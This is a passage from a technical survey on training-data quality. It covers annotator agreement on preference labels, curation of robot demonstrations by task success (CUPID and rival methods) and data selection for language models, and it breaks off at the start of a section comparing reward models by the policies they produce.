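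For a plain choice between two responses shown in random order, kappa and alpha add little to the raw percentage agreement. Each position wins about half the time, so both statistics are roughly $2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement as a proportion. *PADMÉ* (2026) builds synthetic preference pairs for testing AI evaluators. Filtering raised its labels' agreement with the human majority from 73.3% to 84.6%, and alpha from 0.468 to 0.694. The formula gives almost the same alphas, 0.466 and 0.692.

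### The case for agreement

If annotators make mistakes independently, they rarely all make the same one. Suppose three annotators are each right 70% of the time. All three are right on $0.7^3 = 34.3\%$ of pairs and all three are wrong on $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$. So they are unanimous on 37% of pairs, and the unanimous label is right $34.3/37 = 92.7\%$ of the time.

Experiments also suggest that votes can separate clear pairs from doubtful ones. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, used three votes from language models to label each pair. Four people then judged 50 pairs with a 3–0 vote and 50 with a 2–1 vote. They agreed more often on the 3–0 pairs, both with one another and with the models. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, collected 20 votes per pair from two language models. Human annotators agreed 66%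 of the time on pairs with the closest votes and 79% of the time on pairs with the most lopsided votes.

### Three labels on one pair, or one label on each of three

Cleaner labels cost more. A developer who can afford 3,000 labels could have three people judge each of 1,000 pairs, or one person judge each of 3,000 pairs. In the table, every annotator is still right 70% of the time. The last column uses the rule for close pairs from the discussion of random flips: a label that is right with probability $c$ carries about $(2c-1)^2$ as much information as one that is always right.

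| Use of 3,000 labels | Pairs kept | Share of labels right | Worth in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three per pair, keep unanimous pairs | 370 | 92.7% | 270 |
| Three per pair, keep every majority label | 1,000 | 78.4% | 323 |
| One per pair | 3,000 | 70% | 480 |

The 3,000 single labels include 900 mistakes, yet they are nearly twice as useful as the 370 unanimous ones. This is partly because the unanimity rule discards all 630 pairs with a 2–1 vote, which the developer has already paid to label. In those pairs, two opposing votes cancel and leave one, so the majority is still right 70% of the time, exactly as often as a single annotator.

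The result does not depend on the figure of 70%. With annotators who are right with probability $p$ and wrong with probability $q = 1-p$, the unanimous pairs are worth

$$\frac{(1-pq)^2}{3\,(1-3pq)}$$

times as much as the single labels. This ratio is between one third, for nearly perfect annotators, and three quarters, for annotators who barely beat guessing. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reached a similar conclusion for crowdsourced labels in general, through theory and experiments. When examples are cheap and labels expensive, labelling many examples once is better than labelling a few repeatedly, provided that the annotators' quality is above a threshold.

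The condition that examples are cheap usually holds for preference pairs, because generating more responses with a language model costs little. But the developer also has to train on eight times as many pairs, and a project with only a few hundred suitable prompts cannot spread its labels across more prompts than that.

The arithmetic also holds only if all pairs are equally hard. Suppose annotators are right 95% of the time on half the pairs and 55% of the time on the other half. Three annotators will agree on 86% of the easy pairs but only 26% of the hard ones, so 77% of the unanimous pairs are easy. The filter therefore changes the mix of pairs as well as the accuracy of their labels. This may hurt training, since Lee and colleagues found that policies trained on the pairs with the widest quality gaps were worse than policies trained on a random third of the data.

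### The CharacterFlywheel experiment

The most direct test comes from *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared responses by how engaging they were. In one experiment, three annotators independently judged each pair of responses in a sample of user conversations, and the team built three training sets from their labels. The first contained only the pairs with a unanimous label, the second contained every label, including those that contradicted each other, and the third contained every pair once, with one of its three labels picked at random.

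They trained two kinds of reward model on each set. A pointwise model scores each response separately, like the reward models described so far. A pairwise model reads both responses and picks one. The table shows reward accuracy on two test sets, one with a randomly picked label for each pair and one with only unanimous pairs.

| Training data | Pointwise, random labels | Pointwise, unanimous pairs | Pairwise, random labels | Pairwise, unanimous pairs |
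|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three sets | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

Filtering by agreement made almost no difference to reward accuracy. On unanimous test pairs, the three pointwise models are within 0.4 points of one another (70.86%, 70.59% and 70.96%), and the three pairwise models are within 0.8 points. No training set is best in every column.

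Nie and colleagues do not report how many pairs each training set contained, which limits what one can conclude. The unanimous set necessarily has fewer pairs than the random-label set, and the set with all labels has three labels per pair. Since the unanimous set gave the same accuracy with less data, its pairs may well have been more useful on average. Training on a random subset of the same size would have tested this. But identifying the unanimous pairs took three labels per pair, whereas the random-label set needs only one. A developer could have bought the random-label set for a third of the price, or spent the savings on more pairs, which the experiment did not test.

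The paper does not give the size of the test sets either. With 2,000 test pairs, the standard error of each accuracy would be about one percentage point, which is larger than any difference between training sets on unanimous pairs.

Theory also predicts no difference for a large dataset. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers one response and $q$ prefers the other. Among unanimous pairs, the odds change from $p/q$ to $(p/q)^3$. The reward gap in a Bradley-Terry model is the logarithm of the odds, so training on unanimous pairs triples the gap. Reward accuracy stays the same because it depends only on which response scores higher.

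### Agreement in the test set

Changing the test labels affected accuracy more than changing the training labels did. The pointwise baseline, which had not trained on any of the three sets, scored 59.0% on randomly picked labels and 66.8% on unanimous pairs. This difference of nearly 8 points is about twice the 4-point gain from training. (The baseline had presumably learned from earlier preference data, since an untrained reward model would score about 50%.) When annotators split 2–1, a randomly picked label goes against the majority a third of the time, so even a model that always predicts the majority would score only 67% on those pairs.

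In *RMB*, GPT-4's labels matched human judgements on 75.4% of a random sample of helpfulness pairs, and on 84.7% of a separate set on which all three annotators had agreed. Comparing two published accuracies therefore requires knowing whether the test sets include disputed pairs.

Nie and colleagues conclude that testing on unanimous pairs is essential, because the pointwise models' gains nearly disappeared on randomly picked labels. The pairwise models, however, gained 1.5 to 2.4 points on those labels. If label errors are random, 3,000 single-labelled test pairs should also detect a difference between two reward models better than 370 unanimous ones, for the same reason as in training. Unanimous pairs are more useful when the test set cannot grow or the accuracy has to be easy to interpret.

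High accuracy on either kind of test pair doesn't guarantee a better policy. One *CharacterFlywheel* release scored unusually well on a reward model but didn't improve engagement. Zhou and colleagues tested whether votes could help with this. They ranked reward models by their accuracy on *RMB*, and again by how well each one picked the best of five responses to questions from other benchmarks. If disputed test pairs are mostly noise, giving them less weight should bring the two rankings closer.

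Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B each judged every pair ten times, and the pair's weight was the share of the 20 votes that went to the more popular response. Weighting raised the pairwise accuracy of all eight conventional reward models by 2 to 4 points, but changed the order only among four that had been within 1.3 points of one another. It did not improve the match between the rankings.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the weights favoured pairs that are easy for large language models and so made the test less demanding. Ten votes from one model also share its biases, so they are much weaker evidence than votes from ten people. The experiment does not rule out that human votes would help.

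### Why annotators disagree

The arithmetic so far treats disagreement as error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what people disagree about. It uses MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, including pairs that its makers had left out because of high disagreement. A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all of them reported only ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

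Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
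| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two replies were 356 and 53 words long. In another, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply described the server's strengths, and the other displayed a command prompt for the user's input.

Fifty pairs per dataset is a small sample, and two responses can differ in length without that being the reason for an annotator's choice. The researchers agreed moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6. Even so, errors in a response seem to explain only a minority of the disagreements, and some of those may reflect different views of how much an error matters.

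Reward models do not detect these splits. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's average helpfulness ratings, which run from 1 to 5, and it treated strong splits much more like agreement than like ties. The average gap between its two predicted ratings was 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed, 1.34 on pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

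They also checked whether a small reward gap could identify the strongly split pairs. For Bradley-Terry models, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label did not improve this, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 66.3% to 64.8% on MultiPref and from 68.3% to 67.8% on HelpSteer2. These small differences fit the *CharacterFlywheel* result.

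A reward model can learn to detect annotator disagreement if its design allows for it. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict a mean and a variance for each response's reward, so that a divisive response could have a high variance. This raised the area under the curve for detecting disagreement to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, with the same accuracy as the ordinary model. Disputed pairs were useful training data here because the model learned from them what people disagree about, and a unanimity filter would have removed them.

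### The same person three days later

People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. This rate of agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

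With 75 judgements, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, but it is somewhat larger because the judgements come from only ten people. Differences in taste between people cannot explain these changes. Suppose each participant has a stable preference, and each judgement matches it independently with probability $c$. Then $c^2 + (1-c)^2 = 0.68$, which gives $c = 0.8$. Under this model, one label in five goes against the preference of the person who gave it. The true share may be lower, because some participants may have switched to "about the same" on the second visit instead of reversing their choice.

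The researchers dealt with this by testing their reward model only on pairs with a strong preference. That makes the test more stable but less informative about close decisions, where most of the inconsistency was.

Some annotators' answers may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that one annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems that differed only in wording.

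Removing inconsistent annotators can change the majority label. In a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The link between consistency and higher ratings may be partly mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

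### Weighting annotators instead of counting votes

When the same people label many pairs, a developer can estimate how reliable each of them is. Suppose one annotator, who is right 90% of the time, prefers response A, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, prefer B. If A is better, the probability of these votes is $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$. If B is better, it is $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$. With no other information, the probability that A is better is 80%, even though the majority chose B.

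Since nobody knows the annotators' reliabilities in advance, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate them from the votes. They guess the true preference for each pair, use these guesses to estimate how often each annotator is right, and repeat both steps until the estimates settle. They then drop the pairs whose most likely label is a tie and train a policy with DPO on the rest. They give more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree, but an evenly split pair still gets at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

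The table gives win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained on MultiPref. The AlpacaEval 2 figures adjust for length, and Arena-Hard is a set of harder requests.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on majority labels | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Weighting by agreement, without reliability estimates | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Labels from reliability estimates, without weighting | 37.5% | 45.4% |
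| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Weighting pairs by agreement alone gave about the same results as ordinary DPO. Most of the improvement came from estimating each annotator's reliability from their record across many pairs, which provides information that the vote on a single pair does not contain.

Some of the gain may come from dropping doubtful pairs. The method classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging, so it trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. Huang and colleagues did not compare this with removing the same number at random. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so for that dataset they treated the first rating of every response as coming from one person, the second from another, and so on. The method still improved most results, which supports this explanation.

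### Shared bias and legitimate difference

Agreement fails as a sign of quality when annotators share a bias. If a wrong answer fools 70% of annotators, three annotators will be unanimous on 37% of such pairs, and their unanimous label will be wrong 92.7% of the time. Suppose these pairs make up a fifth of a dataset and annotators are right 70% of the time on the rest. Keeping only the unanimous pairs then raises the overall share of correct labels from 62% to 76%. A spot check would show a clear improvement even though the labels on the misleading pairs had become less accurate.

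Agreement can hide mistakes that annotators share, and adding annotators from the same pool makes this worse. Ten crowdworkers who never click on a link are no more likely than three to notice that it is broken. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks have the same problem, since an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every one.

This is why the *CharacterFlywheel* result may not carry over to factual questions. Nie and colleagues caution that engagement is subjective and that tasks that require factual precision may need stricter agreement. For image generation, they kept only examples on which reviewers agreed. Stricter agreement will help with factual questions if annotators make careless, independent mistakes, but if they all lack the knowledge to judge an answer, the developer needs one person who can check it.

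Agreement is also a poor guide to usefulness when people have good reasons to differ. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers to some type of question and 40% prefer detailed ones. Three annotators will be unanimous on 28% of such pairs, and 77% of the unanimous labels will favour the short answer. A reward model trained only on these unanimous labels will learn that 77% of users prefer short answers. Its reward gap between the short and detailed answers will be 1.22, three times the correct value of 0.41.

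The problem will not show up in reward accuracy, because the short answer ranks first either way, but it will affect the policy. In RLHF, tripling the gap has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by three, where $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy will give short answers far more often than the labels justify, and the 40% who wanted detail will seldom get it.

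## Demonstrations scored by the behaviour they produce

A demonstration is an example of good behaviour that a policy learns to imitate, such as a recording of a person guiding a robot arm or a well-written answer to a question. A developer can correct a wrong preference label by flipping it, but a demonstration has no label to flip. Two recordings can show people successfully putting a cup on a shelf in different ways, but a robot that learns from one may break more cups than a robot that learns from the other.

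Training on demonstrations minimises the imitation loss, which measures how badly the policy predicts the demonstrator's next action. A developer could derive influence scores from this loss on held-out demonstrations, as with reward models. But a robot's owner cares about whether it completes the task, and a policy can get better at predicting the demonstrator while getting worse at the task, or vice versa. Robotics shows this clearly because a trial run usually ends in an obvious success or failure.

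### Low imitation error without success

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained several types of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a cheap robot arm picking up a ball and dropping it in a basket. He compared the policies' errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 trial runs. Diffusion Policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones, had the lowest errors but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs, the arm never left its resting position.

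Each original demonstration accurately recorded a success, but began with a pause before the person moved the arm. During that pause, staying still is the correct prediction, and a policy that learns it too well never starts moving. Testing on held-out demonstrations could not detect this failure, because the person always moved eventually. When Cowling cut the pause out of the training data, success in otherwise matching models rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70.

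Error and success diverge partly because Cowling measured error over longer stretches of movement for some policies than for others. Two types, SmolVLA and π0.5, are directly comparable. With 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of runs and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all of that difference came from runs in which SmolVLA's arm never started moving, and once the arm was moving, the two succeeded about equally often.

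Within a single training run, choosing the version with the lowest validation loss can also mean choosing a worse policy. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of robotic chess, a policy trained on 100 simulated demonstrations had its lowest validation loss after about 2,000 updates, when its success rate was zero. The loss then more than doubled while the success rate rose to 10%.

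Small errors also add up. A policy that makes a fatal mistake at 1% of steps predicts the demonstrators' actions very well, but its chance of getting through 200 steps is $0.99^{200}$, or 13%. Even a minor mistake can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covers, where its next action is likely to be worse.

### From trial runs to a score for each demonstration

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces validation loss with task success. It runs the trained policy several times and gives each run $\tau$ a return $R(\tau)$ of 1 if the robot completes the task and −1 if it fails. The expected return $J$ is the average return over all the runs the policy might produce, so a success rate of 75% gives $J = 0.5$.

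Putting $-J$ in place of the validation loss in the influence formula gives demonstration $\xi$ the score

$$\Psi(\xi) = -\nabla J^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\xi),$$

where $\ell(\xi)$ is the imitation loss on that demonstration and $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. A positive score means that giving the demonstration more weight should raise the expected return.

The difficulty lies in $\nabla J$. Whether a run succeeds depends on how ropes bend and boxes slide, and nobody has a formula for that. But the expected return is a sum over possible runs, $J = \sum_\tau p(\tau) R(\tau)$, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Therefore

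$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of a run is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability that the policy chooses the action and the probability that the world responds as it did. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on the parameters. The unknown physics drops out:

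$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau} \nabla \log \pi(a' \mid s')\Big].$$

Reinforcement learning has used this estimator, called REINFORCE, for decades. With $m$ recorded runs, an average replaces the expectation, and the score becomes

$$\hat\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} R(\tau_k) \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau_k} \Big[-\nabla \log \pi(a' \mid s')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\xi)\Big].$$

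The term in square brackets estimates how much the demonstration raised the probability of one action in one run. A demonstration's score rises if it made the actions in successful runs more likely and falls if it made the actions in failed runs more likely.

Suppose a robot can move a bin by sliding or lifting it, and it learns from 80 demonstrations of sliding and 40 of lifting. Its policy has one parameter and learns to lift a third of the time. If lifting always works and sliding always fails, $J$ is $-1/3$. The formula gives each lifting demonstration a score of $+4/3$ and each sliding demonstration $-2/3$. Dividing the sliding score by 120 gives a predicted increase in $J$ of 0.0056 when one sliding demonstration is removed. Retraining on the other 119 also raises $J$ by 0.0056.

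The estimate can work even if no run succeeds. If the robot happened to slide in every recorded run, the scores would be $+1$ and $-0.5$, which rank the demonstrations in the same order.

Agia and colleagues' actual calculation departs from this derivation. Diffusion Policy has no simple formula for $\log \pi$, and when they substituted the imitation loss, the demonstrations with the highest influence rarely resembled the actions they were supposed to explain. So they replaced both the log-probability and the loss with the squared size of the network's output, which doesn't measure error. Research on image generators had found that this substitution better predicts the effect of removing data. With these changes, the derivation only motivates the method, so evidence for the scores has to come from experiments.

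### What CUPID kept

Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on three tasks with a real robot arm, scoring the demonstrations for each task with 25 trial runs. In one task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf, and the 120 demonstrations showed sliding and lifting in the same two-to-one ratio as the example above. They then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable. The original policy slid the bin and failed every time. After curation, the success rate was between 84% and 88%.

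In the second task, the robot had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. Most demonstrations with a white background showed the horizontal pull. The policy learned to associate the two, so it often pulled horizontally in front of a white background and made the upper book fall. CUPID discarded half of the demonstrations, which weakened the association, and success rose from 44% to 84% (11 and 21 of 25 test runs). With so few runs, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 64 points. In the third task, tying a rope in a figure of eight, success rose by 38% on average.

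None of the horizontal pulls was badly performed, so a person grading them by eye would have had no reason to reject them. Grading can even favour the wrong demonstrations. DemInf, which gives higher scores to varied but predictable movements, scored the lifting demonstrations low because they varied more than the sliding ones, and the policy trained on its selection kept sliding.

The same pattern appeared in simulation, on three tasks from robomimic, a public collection of robot demonstrations labelled by operator skill. DemInf selected demonstrations with higher skill labels than CUPID did, but the policies trained on CUPID's selections performed as well or better. Removing demonstrations in order of skill, lowest first, reduced success on two of the three tasks.

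The number of demonstrations worth keeping varied widely between tasks. About 15% were enough for lifting a cube, but on Square, where the robot fits a nut over a peg, removing almost any demonstration hurt the policy. On a harder two-armed task, a policy trained on fewer than a third of the 300 available demonstrations, chosen by a version of CUPID that also penalises erratic ones, beat the published Diffusion Policy.

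Other tests confirm that appearance is a poor guide. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (2026) reports that choosing demonstrations by one published measure of smoothness cut success by about a third compared with choosing the same number at random. Even finding real defects may not help much. In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) mixed 16 good demonstrations with 64 in which a robot drops a bowl. Selecting by the score that best separated the two kinds (AUC 0.804) produced a policy that succeeded 13% of the time, while selecting by a cruder score (AUC 0.638) produced one that succeeded 90% of the time. The test covered one task with three random seeds, and every selection kept 60 of the 80 demonstrations, at least 44 of them defective, so the ranking of the scores might not hold elsewhere.

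### A replication and some cheaper rivals

*CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests its own version of CUPID on Square. The table compares that version's success rates with those of a random selection of the same size. Training on all 300 demonstrations gave a success rate of 79.7%.

| Demonstrations kept | CUPID | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 77.2% | 70.7% |
| 75% | 82.0% | 76.3% |

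None of CUPID's gains over random selection or the full data was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, though a useful gain remains possible. Keeping the smoothest half of the demonstrations gave 77.6%, without any trial runs. Square is a hard test for CUPID, since Agia and colleagues had also found little to gain there.

A more worrying problem is that the scores were unstable. Xu and colleagues trained three scoring policies, each with its own 100 trial runs, and the correlations between their rankings were only 0.16 to 0.31. When they used each ranking to select a quarter of the demonstrations, 22% to 24% of the demonstrations in any two selections combined appeared in both, compared with about 14% for random selections.

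To avoid trial runs, *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) returns to scoring demonstrations by their influence on validation loss. Its method, QoQ, scores each moment of a demonstration against only the most similar moment in a few trusted demonstrations, because footage of a robot turning a screw is little help in judging how well it picks up a can. It then averages these scores over the whole demonstration. On real robots, QoQ raised success by up to 30% over methods that select demonstrations by similarity of appearance or movement. In the simulated test, half of the training recordings were failures, which are probably easier to find than the less useful successes.

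Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, avoid training as well. Their method, PICKER, runs an existing policy on every demonstration and records the direction of its errors. If the policy reaches too far left both in the target task and in a similar-looking demonstration of another task, training on that demonstration should correct both errors. For a policy whose last layer is linear, this follows from the gradients:

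$$\nabla \ell(z)^{\top} \nabla \ell(z') = \big(\phi(s)^{\top}\phi(s')\big)\,\big(e^{\top} e'\big),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are moments from the two demonstrations, $\phi$ is the policy's internal representation of the state, and $e$ is its error. Two moments help each other when the policy represents them similarly and errs in the same direction on both.

The table shows results for Octo, a small policy. Each method chose 450 of 4,500 demonstrations of other tasks. DataMIL estimates how a target metric depends on which data the policy trains on. *DataMIL* (2025) estimates that this takes several times as much compute as training on all the data. RoboDrop compares gradients during a short training run.

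| Selection method | Success rate | Minutes of scoring per task |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.9% | none |
| QoQ | 29.8% | 13.1 |
| DataMIL | 30.8% | 505.3 |
| RoboDrop | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| PICKER | 35.3% | 2.1 |

The method that used the most computation did no better than chance. Jeong and colleagues adapted the competing methods themselves, so the methods' original developers might get better results from them. The comparison did not include CUPID. PICKER's selections overlapped by 90% when it was rerun with a new random seed, compared with 40% to 55% for the methods that involve training. Surprisingly, computing the gradient similarity exactly lowered PICKER's success rate by 3.3 points, so a more accurate estimate of a single training step evidently does not guarantee a better selection.

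### When a clumsy recovery is worth more than a clean success

An expert's demonstrations show only the situations an expert gets into. Suppose a robot trained on them grasps an object 70% of the time and never recovers from a miss. A developer then adds demonstrations in which a less skilled person misses, backs off and tries again. The robot copies the misses along with the recoveries, so its first grasp now works only 60% of the time, but it recovers from a share $r$ of its misses. Its success rate is

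$$0.6 + 0.4\,r,$$

which is better than 70% if $r$ is above 25%. If the first grasp had originally worked 95% of the time and copying the misses lowered this to 85%, $r$ would have to be above 67%. Clumsy demonstrations are therefore most useful to a robot that often fails.

The evidence is mixed on whether demonstrations of retries and recoveries improve a policy. Developers sometimes record them on purpose to make a policy more robust. In the rope-tying task, the lower-quality demonstrations included retries and recoveries, and the policy improved when CUPID removed many of these demonstrations. *RaC* (2025), by contrast, treats recovery as a separate skill. People record recoveries and corrections alongside full demonstrations, and the policy becomes more robust with no change to the imitation loss.

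One possible explanation is that the rope-tying policy had to learn from whole recordings, including the mistakes, and CUPID could only keep or discard entire recordings. In the grasping example, training on the recovery without the miss before it would leave the first grasp at 70%, and any $r$ above zero would help.

Clean held-out demonstrations contain no missed grasps, so a score based on them can hardly reward a demonstration of recovering from one. A smoothness score will probably penalise it. In trial runs, the robot does miss. If it then gets stuck and fails, a demonstration of recovery makes the actions that kept it stuck less likely, and CUPID's formula raises the demonstration's score for that.

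### Demonstrations for language models

A demonstration for a language model is a prompt with an example answer, and the imitation loss measures how poorly the model predicts each word of that answer. Xia and colleagues designed LESS to find demonstrations that teach a particular skill. They first train the model briefly on a random 5% of the data and save a copy after each of four passes. The score of training example $z$ for a trusted example $z'$ is

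$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \eta_i \cos\big(\nabla \ell(z';\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z;\theta_i)\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model after pass $i$, $\eta_i$ is the average learning rate, and $\Gamma$ is the update that Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, would make from $z$. LESS uses the cosine, which ignores the length of the gradients, because long answers tend to have shorter gradients and a plain dot product would favour brief ones.

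The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with about 270,000 demonstrations to choose from. MMLU consists of exam questions, TydiQA of questions about passages in nine languages, and BBH of reasoning problems.

| Test | All data | Random 5% | LESS 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| TydiQA | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| BBH | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 |

LESS beat random selection on every test but beat training on the full data only on TydiQA, where it had just nine trusted examples. With Mistral-7B, it beat training on the full data on all three tests. For a question in Bengali, methods based on wording or internal representations selected Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, whereas LESS selected an English example of the same kind of task. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one GPU. LESS selects data to lower validation loss, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge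 that a lower loss does not always produce better answers.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-DPO*, measure what a training step does instead of predicting it from gradients. They worked with models that answer questions about images. From each cluster of similar prompts they take 5% of the demonstrations as probes. They record the model's loss on each of 1,024 probes, make one training step on the whole batch, and record the losses again. A probe's gain is

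$$g = \log \frac{\text{loss before the step}}{\text{loss after the step}}.$$

A probe whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8 has a gain of 0.11. One whose loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4 has a gain of 0.22, so it ranks higher even though its loss fell by less. Sun and colleagues then discard the updated model and start again from the original with a new batch, 16 times in all.

Every two probes in a batch form a pair, and the one with the larger gain counts as preferred. A small network learns from these pairs to score demonstrations, using the same Bradley-Terry loss that trains a reward model. It then scores the whole dataset. The final selection is based on the sum of this score, a quality rating from another AI model, and a bonus for differing from the demonstrations already chosen.

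On Vision-Flan, a dataset of 186,000 demonstrations, models trained on the selected 5%, 10% and 15% reached 100.8%, 102.6% and 102.7% of the full-data performance across a set of benchmarks. Models trained on random selections reached 93.0%, 95.3% and 93.8%. On a second dataset, of 98,572 reasoning examples, models trained on the selected data again outperformed full-data training at all three sizes, though a simpler selection method did better at 15%. Scoring the second dataset took about 19 GPU-hours.

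Most of the improvement comes from the quality rating and the diversity bonus rather than the learned score. At 10% of Vision-Flan, selecting by the learned score alone gave 92.3%, worse than random selection. The quality rating and diversity bonus together gave 100.2%, and adding the learned score raised this to 102.6%. Random selection did worse with 15% of the data than with 10%, which suggests that differences of a point or two may be noise.

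The learned score's weak result makes sense, because the gain measures how quickly the model learns a demonstration, not whether learning it improves anything else. Sun and colleagues found that the gain favours a narrow group of easy examples. LESS at least compares each demonstration with trusted examples of the desired skill. Unlike CUPID, neither method uses the finished model's behaviour to score demonstrations.

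### The price of measuring success

Reward accuracy is easier to measure precisely than a robot's success rate. On the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, and the reward model only has to score each response once. At Cowling's limit of 30 seconds per run, the same number of robot trials could take 25 hours, plus the time a person needs to reset the scene after each one. With 25 trials, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points.

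The effect of a single demonstration is far smaller than that. In the example with the bin, removing one sliding demonstration raises the success rate from 33.3% to 33.6%. Detecting this difference by retraining would take roughly 220,000 trials of each policy. CUPID avoids this by using the same few runs to score every demonstration, though scoring them still takes about as much computation as training the policy.

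Agia and colleagues argue that the scores can be rough, since curation only has to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones. In their simulations, 25 to 50 runs were enough on the two easier tasks and 50 to 100 on the hardest. But they judged this by the average skill label of the selected demonstrations, which can stabilise long before the ranking of individual demonstrations does. Xu and colleagues used 100 runs per scoring policy and still got rankings that disagreed.

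Noise in the final test can also make a useless selection look good. Xu and colleagues first saved several versions of each policy during training, tested each version over 50 runs, and reported the best result. By this measure, keeping the shortest 75% of the demonstrations raised success on Square from 76.7% to 86.7%. They then tested only the final version, over 200 runs with new starting conditions. Across the same training seeds, policies trained on the full data succeeded in 80.5% of runs, and those trained on the shortest demonstrations succeeded in 79.5%.

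Testing a language model doesn't require anyone to reset a scene between trials. When a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, a developer can run thousands of trials at little cost. Answers to open-ended requests require judgement, and developers often use a reward model to decide whether each one succeeded.

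## Whether more accurate reward models give better policies

Scoring a label by its effect on reward accuracy makes sense only if more accurate reward models produce better policies. The most direct test is to train the same policy with many reward models and compare the results. Malik and colleagues did this with 17 reward models when they built RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

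### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik and colleagues started every run from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained on demonstrations but not yet on preferences. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged its scores on nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1. They also tried each reward model in best-of-16 sampling, where the policy generates 16 answers to a question and the reward model picks one. Best-of-16 used a different set of tests, so the table's last two columns are not comparable with each other.

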